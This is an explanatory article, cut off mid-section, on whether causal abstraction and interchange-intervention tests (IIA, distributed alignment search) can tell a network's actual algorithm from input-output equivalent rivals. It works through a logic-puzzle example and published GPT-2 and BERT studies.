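# Can causal abstraction tell a model's real algorithm from another with the same outputs?

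## Two algorithms, one set of outputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training automatically adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough, but it doesn't produce a description of the resulting procedure. Researchers therefore propose a short, human-readable algorithm and specify where in the network they think each step happens. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for judging such proposals. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if altering a part of the network always has the same effect as altering the matching part of the algorithm.

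Researchers want such a standard because very different algorithms can produce identical outputs, so correct outputs are weak evidence of which algorithm a model uses. It is less clear how much the standard helps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found tiny networks in which several incompatible algorithms perfectly pass a causal test of this kind.

### Function and algorithm

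A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a way of getting from the input to the output; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes it roughly as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem. Marr, a vision scientist writing in 1982, explained the difference with a supermarket cash register. The register computes addition, whose properties (order makes no difference, adding zero changes nothing) hold however anyone writes the numbers or carries out the sum. It can reach the same total by different algorithms. It might work in decimal, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9, or it might convert the prices to binary, add them and convert back.

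An example small enough to check by hand comes from Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, on a logic puzzle about six symbols. Three facts matter: whether one pair of symbols differs (call this o1), whether a second pair differs (o2), and whether a third pair matches (o3). Each is true or false, which the table below writes as 1 or 0. The correct answer, y, is true when o1 and o2 are both true or when o3 is true. Here are two ways to compute it:

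- Algorithm A computes p = o1 AND o2, then y = p OR o3.
- Algorithm B computes q = o1 OR o3 and r = o2 OR o3, then y = q AND r.

| o1 | o2 | o3 | p (A) | y (A) | q (B) | r (B) | y (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 | **0** |
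| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The two y columns match in every row, so A and B are input-output equivalent. The network answered 99.7% of test puzzles correctly, but even a perfect score on every possible puzzle would fit A and B equally well. Li and colleagues trained the network only on puzzles paired with answers, so the training examples didn't favour either algorithm.

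The inner columns of the table show that A and B are not one algorithm in two notations. In the rows where p is 0, the pair (q, r) takes all four of its possible values. In the rows where q and r are both 1, p is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. So no relabelling turns the internal states of A into those of B, or the reverse. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order. A and B are only weakly equivalent. Buller adds that anything computable in one way is computable in indefinitely many ways, so other algorithms would give the same outputs as A and B.

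The philosophers Buller and Flanagan disagree about whether it matters which algorithm a system uses. Flanagan was willing to count every input-output equivalent description of a program as a genuine explanation of it. His example is a computer that returns (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n for each whole number n. Its last step might add n or 2n − n. Buller replies that these are incompatible hypotheses about the states the machine passes through, even though both give the right number. His reply applies to neural networks only if a network has a definite sequence of steps for a hypothesis to be right about, and whether it does is disputed.

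Simplicity doesn't settle which algorithm the model uses either, although A needs two operations and B needs three. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. Response times did not depend on where in the list the digit stood, which suggests that people scanned the whole list, even though stopping at the first match would have been more efficient. If brains use an inefficient procedure for such a basic task, there is no obvious reason to assume that training gives a network the one with the fewest operations.

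### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network works in layers. The input enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and the activations at layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the activations of the final layer as the output. Training sets the functions f, while the activations change with every input. Anyone who has the network on their own machine can read all the activations and overwrite any of them.

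To compare a network with an algorithm, it helps to write both in the same form. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the definition in full: every variable has a set of possible values and a function, its mechanism, that produces its value from the values of its "parent" variables. Provided the dependencies contain no loops, one runs the model by starting from the variables without parents and working forward. Geiger and colleagues write a circuit of three logic gates in this form, and also a small network with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output. A and B fit it just as easily:

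```
Algorithm A:   o1, o2 → p     p, o3 → y
Algorithm B:   o1, o3 → q     o2, o3 → r     q, r → y
```

An intervention overrides the rule of one variable with a constant. This cuts the variable off from its usual causes and leaves every other rule in place, so that one can run the altered model and see what follows. In A, forcing p to 1 makes the output 1 on every input. Forcing p to 0 makes the output equal to o3, which changes the answer on just one input, the one where o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false. B reacts quite differently. Forcing q to 0 makes the output 0 everywhere, including the five inputs whose correct answer is 1. Forcing q to 1 makes the output equal to r, that is, to o2 OR o3. (Forcing r has the same effects with o1 in place of o2.)

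A and B give the same output for every input, but they can respond differently when their internal variables are forced to particular values. While o3 is true, no value of p can switch off A's output, but forcing a single variable can switch off B's. Setting p to 0 makes A copy o3, but no setting of q, r or both makes B do so.

The comparison is easy here because the variables are named, but GPT-2's activations aren't labeled p or q. A researcher has to propose a site for the variable, meaning a place in the network that holds its value, and decoding the value from the activations there is not enough to justify the proposal. If a layer still holds the information about o1 and o2, a sufficiently capable decoder can compute o1 AND o2 from it, even if the network never does. Joshi and colleagues explain more generally that decoding a concept from activations shows an association, and that a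 claim about how perturbing the decoded concept changes the output needs evidence from interventions.

Still, recordings from inside a system can help greatly in telling two algorithms apart. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two tiny systems of noisy units, one a recurrent network whose units feed back into each other and the other a feed-forward chain. Two time steps after the input arrives, the two systems' outputs have exactly the same probabilities, so no number of input-output trials at that delay gives evidence for one over the other. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. This is a best case, because the researchers had a complete description of both candidates beforehand and knew which unit to record. Someone studying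 a trained language model has neither advantage.

### Underdetermination and identifiability

Evidence underdetermines a choice between explanations when it fits two or more incompatible ones equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the purchase could be one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

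The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes choices that the current evidence leaves open from choices that all possible evidence would leave open. More puzzles and answers will never help us tell A from B, but other kinds of evidence might. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

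Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data, under given modelling assumptions, fix its parameters uniquely. They call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Under their definition, two explanations conflict if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

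The second half of that definition makes uniqueness harder to reach. He and colleagues trained thirty small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all thirty reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of hidden units that reliably carried the running answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks therefore differ in where they keep the answer, but they could all be following the same algorithm.

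Joshi and colleagues use a more graded notion, which suits the apples and oranges better. They group hypotheses that a given set of interactions cannot distinguish into an equivalence class, and they allow that evidence may identify the class but not which member is correct. Collecting more of the same data does not shrink the class. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore lists non-identifiability separately from estimation error, which is the variation that comes from the choice of dataset or random seed.

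All of this assumes an agreed standard for a valid explanation, but Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that no precise one exists. They instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first specifying what it is. This is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't establish whether a given network runs A or B.

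### Where the choice has consequences

Many algorithms that agree on the tested inputs differ on others. Flanagan's computer returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged, as a program that copies its input would, but for 6 it returns 126.

Trained networks can also produce the same outputs by different algorithms. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models whose training prompts could tie particular tokens (the units of text a language model reads) to particular roles. A model can succeed on such prompts by learning the rule of the task or by memorising which token usually goes with which role. Test prompts that reverse the assignments separate these strategies, because the memorised associations lead to the wrong answer. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and fully biased assignments failed on the reversed prompts, while models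 trained with a larger vocabulary did well at every level of bias. A researcher who knew which strategy a model had learned could have predicted its result.

The table already contains every combination of true and false, so A and B cannot diverge in this way, but their outputs can differ when something breaks. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they run short of critical information, and he used such evidence to reject his own first theory of how the brain matches the images from two eyes. If o3 stops reaching the step that computes y in A, the output is wrong on three of the eight inputs. B uses o3 twice, and if only its connection to q fails, the output is wrong on two.

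Deliberate edits raise the same issue. An engineer who wants a network to ignore o1 and o2 and respond only to o3 can achieve this in A by holding p at 0. B has no internal variable that allows this. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two real networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so identical pictures mean identical outputs for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. The other was trained to produce that picture by gradient descent, the usual training method. Their internals look nothing alike. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, networks with more orderly internals were far better at changing one underlying feature of the image at a time. They also suggest that disorderly internals hold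 back large language models, but the skull networks cannot test that hypothesis.

The main tool for studying the inside of networks like Li and colleagues' GPT-2 is the interchange intervention, or swap. A researcher runs the network on one input while fixing some internal part to the value it takes on another input, makes the matching change in the candidate algorithm, and checks whether the outputs agree. Of all the algorithms that give the right answers on a set of inputs, only some will correctly predict the result of every swap. More exactly, then, the question about A and B is which rival algorithms the swaps exclude, and under what assumptions. The assumptions cover which inputs the researcher swaps between, where in the network a variable such as p is allowed to sit, and how elaborate a translation from activations into values of p the researcher accepts. The translation matters because,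 with a flexible enough one, a researcher might find p in a network that computes q and r.

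## How an interchange intervention tests an algorithm

To test a candidate algorithm, a researcher makes many interchange interventions, or swaps, and counts how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

### The steps of the test

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. The network might add x and y first and then add z, as a person might. Testing this takes six steps.

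1. Write the idea down as a causal model. Here u = x + y, w = z, and the output is u + w.
2. Choose a site for each variable, for example one group of neurons for u and another for w. The inputs and the output need no search, because the researcher already knows how the network encodes them.
3. Pick a base, say (1, 2, 3), and a source, say (4, 5, 6). Run the network on the source and record the activations at the site chosen for u.
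4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that site with the recorded activations. The later layers then compute as usual.
5. Make the matching change in the algorithm. Now u is 4 + 5 = 9 and w is still 3, so the algorithm's output is 12.
6. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with other pairs.

The network returns 6 for this base without a swap. After the swap, it still returns 6 if the site holds nothing that the later layers use, and it returns 15 if everything they use passes through the site. An output of 12 fits the hypothesis that the site holds x + y, but it would also appear if the site held x + z, because each source digit is 3 larger than the matching base digit. A source of (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the two, giving 12 if the site holds x + y and 13 if it holds x + z. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and ideally the test would cover every pair.

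The usual summary of the results is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). For a single variable X and n possible inputs, it is

```
IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s 1[ N(b; site ← s) = H(b; X ← s) ]
```

Here N(b; site ← s) is the network's output on base b when the site holds its value from source s, and H(b; X ← s) is the algorithm's output after the matching change. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The adder has 1,000 inputs, so there are a million pairs of base and source, and a computer can test them all. A language model has far too many inputs for that, so researchers test a sample of pairs.

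*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as an average over a probability distribution of swaps that the researcher chooses. The same network, algorithm and site can therefore get different scores under different distributions. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the rate at which the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

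### Looking for A's variable in a network that computes B

Algorithms A and B from the logic puzzle are small enough to test on every pair of inputs. Suppose a network takes o1, o2 and o3 and has only two hidden units. One holds q = o1 OR o3, the other holds r = o2 OR o3, and the output is q AND r. This network computes B by construction. A researcher who didn't know that might propose A, in which p = o1 AND o2 and the output is p OR o3, and look for p in the hidden layer. The three possible sites are the unit q, the unit r, and both units together.

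The eight inputs give 64 base-source pairs. For each pair, A's output after the swap is p from the source OR o3 from the base. Here is one pair in full:

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In A, the swap changes p from 1 to 0 while o3 stays at 0, so the output should fall to 0. In the network, q and r are both 1 on both the base and source inputs, so overwriting either or both with their source values changes nothing, and the output stays at 1. This pair of inputs therefore counts against A at all three sites (q, r, and the two together).

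The table below gives the full count. The last row is a baseline that compares the network's unaltered output with what A predicts for the swap.

| Site proposed for p | Matches when base o3 = 1 (32 pairs) | Matches when base o3 = 0 (32 pairs) | Total of 64 | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 24 | 20 | 44 | 68.8% |
| r | 24 | 20 | 44 | 68.8% |
| q and r | 20 | 20 | 40 | 62.5% |
| No swap in the network | 32 | 20 | 52 | 81.3% |

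The figures for q can be checked by splitting the bases according to o3. If the base has o3 = 1, A always predicts 1. The network's r is also 1, so after the swap the output equals the source's q, which is 1 for six of the eight sources. The four such bases therefore give 4 × 6 = 24 matches. If the base has o3 = 0, A predicts the source's p, while the network returns the source's q AND the base's o2. For the two bases with o2 = 0, the network returns 0, which matches A's prediction for six sources each. For the two with o2 = 1, it returns the source's q, which equals the source's p for four sources each. These four bases give 12 + 8 = 20 matches. The figures for r follow by symmetry. Swapping both units makes the network return the source's own answer, which matches A's prediction for five of the eight sources for every base, giving 8 × 5 = 40 matches.

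Testing B on the same network gives 64 out of 64 at q, at r, and at both together. The swaps therefore distinguish A from B here.

The site in the last row does nothing, yet it scores 52, higher than any of the three real candidates. A predicts a change of output in only 12 of the 64 pairs, so an inert site matches A's predictions on the other 52. On those 12 pairs, the inert site scores 0, q and r score 4 each, and the two units together score 9. An IIA of 81% can therefore look like substantial support for an algorithm when it mostly reflects pairs in which the output wasn't supposed to change. One remedy is to concentrate on pairs where the swap should change the output, as Geiger and colleagues did in their 2021 analysis. Another is to balance the test set so that each output is correct equally often, which puts a constant guess at 50%.

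A would still fail in this network with a different site or a more elaborate alignment map. The inputs (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) produce the same hidden-layer values, with q and r both at 1, so as sources they must have the same effect at any site in that layer. But for the base (0, 0, 0), A predicts an output of 0 with the first source and 1 with the second, so at least one prediction must be wrong. The argument holds because this hidden layer does not distinguish the two inputs. A layer in a trained network may hold much more than q and r, and then the argument no longer applies.

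### The definition behind the test

A perfect IIA is evidence for a relation that researchers first defined for causal models in general. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces this work to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019). Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models with different variables can both accurately describe the same system. Their answer was the exact transformation, which Geiger and colleagues (2025) restate for neural networks.

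Call the network L, for low-level model, and the algorithm H, for high-level model. The definition needs two translations. One, τ, takes the values of all the network's variables and returns values for the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, takes an intervention on the network and returns the matching intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

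```
τ( Solve(L_i) ) = Solve( H_ω(i) )
```

L_i is the network after intervention i, and Solve gives the values that all of a model's variables take when it runs. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. The two results must be equal. The definition also requires every setting of the algorithm's variables to be the translation of some setting of the network's variables, and every intervention on the algorithm to be the translation of some intervention on the network, so that every part of the algorithm has a counterpart in the network.

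An exact transformation allows τ to mix the network's variables freely. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced, is stricter. Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own set of low-level variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that computes the value of X from that set alone. The sets may not overlap. Neurons outside these sets form a remainder that has no counterpart in the algorithm. In the two-unit network above, Π_q contains one hidden unit, Π_r contains the other, and the functions copy the units' values.

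Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of this kind can be broken into three steps that simplify the network into the algorithm: dropping some variables, merging each remaining group into one variable, and merging values that the algorithm treats as the same. For example, if a site holds 0.7 on some inputs and 0.9 on others, and both mean "true", the last step merges them into one value. The algorithm can also have far fewer connections than the network. In the adder, the neurons at u's site may receive signals from z, and their activations may even vary with z. The hypothesis requires only that this variation not affect the output through that site.

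Constructive abstraction is one of several closely related notions, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus about which suits which situation. They also propose a stronger notion, which requires every mechanism of the algorithm, not only its behaviour under interventions, to correspond to a part of the network.

### What the swaps leave out

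The equation above covers every intervention in the domain of ω, and a neuron can in principle take any numerical value. In practice, researchers can test far fewer interventions, because they need to know what a pattern of activations stands for before they can predict its effect. They don't know in advance which pattern stands for u = 9. The procedure in the 2025 paper is to run the network and the algorithm on the same input and pair the results. If the input is (4, 5, 6), the pattern at the site stands for 9. This procedure assigns no meaning to a pattern that no input produces, so researchers can't use the algorithm to predict that pattern's effect and have nothing to test.

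This restricts the test to values that real inputs produce, which are exactly the values that swaps supply. Lorenz and Tull accordingly treat the interchange test as constructive abstraction limited to such internal states. The pairing procedure can also break down, because two inputs may produce the same activations at the site while the algorithm's variable differs between them. In that case the abstraction relation fails for that site, as it did for p with the inputs (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). (Even when every swapped value is a real one, the site's value comes from the source and the rest of the layer from the base, so the layer as a whole may be in a state that no input produces.)

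IIA is also narrower than the definition because it measures only whether the final output is correct, whereas the definition requires all of the algorithm's variables to have the correct values after an intervention. This makes no difference for A, because p is its only intermediate variable. But in an algorithm with a chain of steps, a swap early in the chain could leave a later variable with the wrong value and still produce the right output.

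Testing variables one at a time can also let a wrong algorithm pass. In the 2021 adder example, Geiger and colleagues test u and w separately, each at its own site, and conclude that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. That inference is sound if the output depends only on those two sites. If something else in the network also affects the output, a candidate can pass every single-variable test and still fail when both variables change together.

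Adding a third hidden unit, t, to the two-unit network shows how. This unit holds the correct answer to the puzzle, and the network outputs 1 if q and r are both 1, or if q and r are both 0 and t is 1. The second condition is never met on ordinary inputs, because t is 1 only when q and r are both 1. It isn't met after a swap at q alone either, because if t is 1, then r is 1 on the base input, and the swap doesn't change r. The same reasoning applies to a swap at r alone. B therefore scores 64 out of 64 at q and the same at r.

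Taking q from one source and r from another gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. When the correct answer for the base is 1, t is 1. If the two sources then supply q = 0 and r = 0, B predicts an output of 0, but the network returns 1. Five bases have the answer 1, two possible sources have q = 0 and two have r = 0, so B fails on 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 of the 512 combinations. A researcher who sampled a few dozen combinations might well miss these failures, and testing q and r separately would never reveal them.

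### Distributed alignment search

So far, each variable has corresponded to its own set of whole neurons. But in a trained network, one neuron can contribute to several variables, and one variable can be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with two hidden neurons to show how this can make a correct algorithm look wrong.

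The network computes x1 AND x2, where each input is 0 or 1. It treats the two inputs as a point in the plane, rotates the point by 20 degrees, and stores the new coordinates in neurons h1 and h2. It returns "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four input pairs. The candidate algorithm has one variable that copies x1, another that copies x2, and an output that is true if both variables are 1.

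With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the intervention replaces the base's value for the variable that copies x1 with the source's value. In the algorithm, both variables are now 1, so the output should be "true". In the network, the base gives the hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the source gives (0.60, 1.28). Swapping the first neuron produces (0.60, 0.94), which sum to 1.54. The network returns "false", so the candidate seems to fail.

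Neither neuron holds x1 by itself. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees turns the base into (0, 1) and the source into (1, 1), and the first coordinate is then exactly x1. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network returns "true" as predicted. With this rotation, the algorithm passes on every pair.

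Here the right angle was known in advance. In a trained network with hundreds of neurons per layer it isn't, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For a layer with d neurons and a variable that is to have k coordinates, each round of training goes like this:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which describes the same activations in new coordinates. At the start of training R is more or less arbitrary.
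3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and keep the other d − k.
4. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the layer, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's output with the one the algorithm predicts for the swap, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the predicted output becomes more probable.

In a formula, the layer's new activations after steps 2 to 4 are

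```
h* = R⁻¹ [ first k coordinates of R·h_s ;  other d − k coordinates of R·h_b ]
```

If the algorithm has two intermediate variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source. During training, Geiger and colleagues mixed swaps of one variable with swaps of both, so the rotation had to work for joint swaps too.

DAS changes only R and keeps the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. It therefore searches for a description of the layer in which the network already behaves as the algorithm predicts, rather than teaching the network to follow the algorithm. Under the formal definition, a perfect result means that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network rewritten in the rotated coordinates. The rewriting loses no information because a rotation can be undone. Each variable again has its own set of coordinates, though these may draw on every neuron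 in the layer.

Searching by gradient descent is also much faster than testing sets of neurons one by one. A layer with 32 neurons has about 600 million possible sets of 16. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS, notes that the standard method requires a manual search over k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns where each variable's block of coordinates ends, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) learns only the k directions that the swap replaces, rather than a full d-by-d rotation.

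All of these versions assume that networks store variables in linear subspaces of activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). But mathematically, the swap would work with any invertible map, including a non-linear one. The 2023 paper uses only rotations, mainly because they are easier to compute.

### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS on a task that psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if (w = x) = (y = z). So the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C).

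The obvious algorithm compares w with x, compares y with z, and compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that a network can implement it exactly. They set a small network's weights by hand and used three shapes as the possible objects, which makes 3⁴ = 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 base-source pairs for testing one comparison at a time and 81³ = 531,441 combinations for testing both at once with separate sources. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm match on all of them.

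A trained network comes with no such guarantee. For the DAS experiment, the 2023 team trained three-layer networks on 1.92 million examples in which each object was a random list of numbers. The networks then answered perfectly on objects they had never seen. The researchers tested three candidate algorithms, all of which solve the task:

- one that computes both comparisons and then combines them;
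- one that computes only the left comparison, w = x, and leaves everything else to the final step;
- one that only stores the identity of the first object, w, and leaves all the comparing to the final step.

The table gives the IIA for a network with 32 neurons per layer and 16 coordinates for each variable. The two outputs were equally common in the test data, so guessing would achieve 0.50. Each figure is the best of three training runs, measured on the swaps used to train the rotation.

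| Candidate algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Left comparison only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In layer 1, the algorithm that stores the first object does no better than chance, while the algorithm with both comparisons is almost perfect. In a smaller network, with 16 neurons per layer and 8 coordinates for each variable, the algorithm with both comparisons scored 1.00. When its variables were aligned with whole neurons instead, the best alignment found by searching groups of neighbouring neurons scored only 0.60, and the alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

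The scores drop in layers 2 and 3, presumably because the network has combined the two comparisons by then. The algorithm may well describe the network correctly in one layer and be impossible to find in the next, so a low score at one site is weak evidence against a candidate until the researcher has tried the other sites.

Two algorithms score 0.99 in layer 1, but they don't contradict each other. The left-comparison algorithm is the full one with the right comparison folded into the last step. Any network that computes both comparisons also computes the left one, so it should pass both tests. In the smaller network, however, the algorithm with both comparisons reached 1.00, while the left comparison alone reached only 0.90. This is odd because a rotation that works for both variables should work just as well for one of them. The most likely explanation is that gradient descent settled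 on a worse rotation for the left comparison. A DAS score measures the best alignment the search found, and a better one may exist.

Conversely, a search over so many rotations could find an alignment where there is no algorithm. To check this, the 2023 team ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers took the experiment as reassurance that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but the results also suggest that a high IIA means less when the layer is very wide compared with the input.

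Even a perfect score on a properly trained network doesn't establish what the site contains. Suppose DAS finds 16 coordinates that behave like the answer to "does w equal x?" They might hold that answer, or they might hold w and x, which a later layer compares. Swapping the whole block has the same effect either way. The researchers therefore ran DAS again inside the block, looking for a smaller part that carried the identity of w alone. The IIA was about 0.50, so they concluded that the network stores the result of the comparison and not the objects.

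The same check gave a different result on a language task. The team took BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and about half of the pairs contained a negation. The candidate algorithm works out whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the answer if there is a negation. In layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable, it achieved an IIA of 1.00. But part of the block for the entailment variable encoded the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. The block therefore held something closer to a record of the two words than a judgement about entailment.

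## Cases in which swaps told rival algorithms apart

Li and colleagues used swaps to find out how their GPT-2 solves the logic puzzle, and concluded that it computes A.

### How Li and colleagues arrived at A

Their first hypothesis had no intermediate variable and said only that some site holds the finished answer, y. They ran DAS at many layers and token positions to look for such a site, allowing it a single direction in activation space. DAS found a near-perfect site at the end of the prompt, where one would expect the answer to be, and an earlier site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78.

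A score like 0.78 is hard to interpret, because the failures might be scattered at random or might all involve one kind of input. To find out, Li and colleagues took a sample of correctly answered puzzles and swapped between every pair, in both directions. They linked two puzzles if both swaps gave the predicted output. If every puzzle in a group is linked to every other, the hypothesis never fails within that group. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues had searched for the largest such group in graphs of 1,000 examples. That criterion excludes an input after one failed swap, so Li and colleagues accepted groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. Because finding the largest group exactly would take too long, their program grew a group from each of the ten best-connected inputs and kept the largest. They then trained a classifier to predict which group a new puzzle belongs to.

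The puzzles fell into two groups, those where p (defined as o1 AND o2) was false and those where it was true. Swaps within a group nearly always succeeded, while swaps between groups often failed.

This pattern fits a site that holds o3 rather than y. After a swap, the network's output would then be p from the base OR o3 from the source. Under the hypothesis, it should be the source's own answer, which is p from the source OR o3 from the source. The two outputs differ only if p differs between the base and source and the source has o3 = 0. Since p is true for a quarter of the inputs, its value differs in 3/8 of the pairs, and half of those have a source with o3 = 0. So 3/16 of the swaps should fail, giving an IIA of 81%, close to what DAS found. Li and colleagues also found o3 at this site when they searched for it directly.

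They therefore split y into p and o3, and searched for p. DAS found a near-perfect site for p at a later token in layer 7, and a weaker one in layer 5. They repeated the diagnosis on the weaker site, which produced a group in which o1 was always false, so they split p into o1 and o2. This completed algorithm A, and they concluded that the network uses A rather than B.

### Whether the swaps exclude B

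Much of this evidence would look the same in a network that computes B, in which q = o1 OR o3, r = o2 OR o3 and y = q AND r. Replacing o3 before it reaches q and r has the same effect as changing the input, and A and B give the same output for every input. So the site with an IIA of 0.78, the two groups, and the sites for o1 and o2 are not evidence for A over B. Only p's near-perfect score is, because p is the only one of these variables that is in A but not in B.

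That score does exclude some networks, such as the one with two hidden units, q and r, where no site for p scored above 69%. But it doesn't exclude every network that computes B. Imagine one that holds o1, o2 and o3 separately in one layer and computes q and r in the next. Swapping o1 and o2 together in the earlier layer makes the output

```
(o1_s OR o3_b) AND (o2_s OR o3_b)  =  (o1_s AND o2_s) OR o3_b
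```

where s marks a value from the source and b a value from the base. The right-hand side is exactly what A predicts for a swap of p. The IIA would be 100%, and A would be a causal abstraction of this network under the formal definition, even though the next layer computes B.

Li and colleagues' search makes this less likely, because they allowed p only one direction, which can't easily carry two separate facts. It could carry their sum, though. Suppose a network counts how many of o1 and o2 are true, and answers "true" if the count plus 2 × o3 is at least 2. It solves every puzzle without ever computing p, q or r as a separate step, and swapping the count also matches A's predictions every time. (Here one could fairly call A a coarser description of the same procedure, with counts of 0 and 1 both read as "p is false".)

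Li and colleagues report searches for o1, o2, o3, p and y, but not for B's two variables, q and r, although that was the obvious check. In a layer that holds only p and o3, q can't pass a swap test because the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) are identical there, while B predicts different outputs for them as sources. With the base (0, 1, 0), it predicts 0 for the first source and 1 for the second. If q and r had failed at every site from p's onwards, B would have become much less plausible. If they had passed, the network might compute q and r later than p, or alongside it, and we could no longer conclude that it uses A rather than B. So there is good evidence that p describes a stage of the network's computation, but the rival algorithm B remains untested.

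### Swaps on which the candidates disagree

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested rival candidates in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which studies how language models look up facts from a list in the prompt. In their example, the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. Earlier work suggested that models find the answer by position, so in this case they would fetch the fourth food or drink, because Tim is fourth. But the model might instead look up whatever goes with the name "Tim" (the lexical mechanism), or follow a pointer to the word "tea" that it set up while reading the list (the reflexive mechanism). All three mechanisms give "tea", so the answer alone can't distinguish them.

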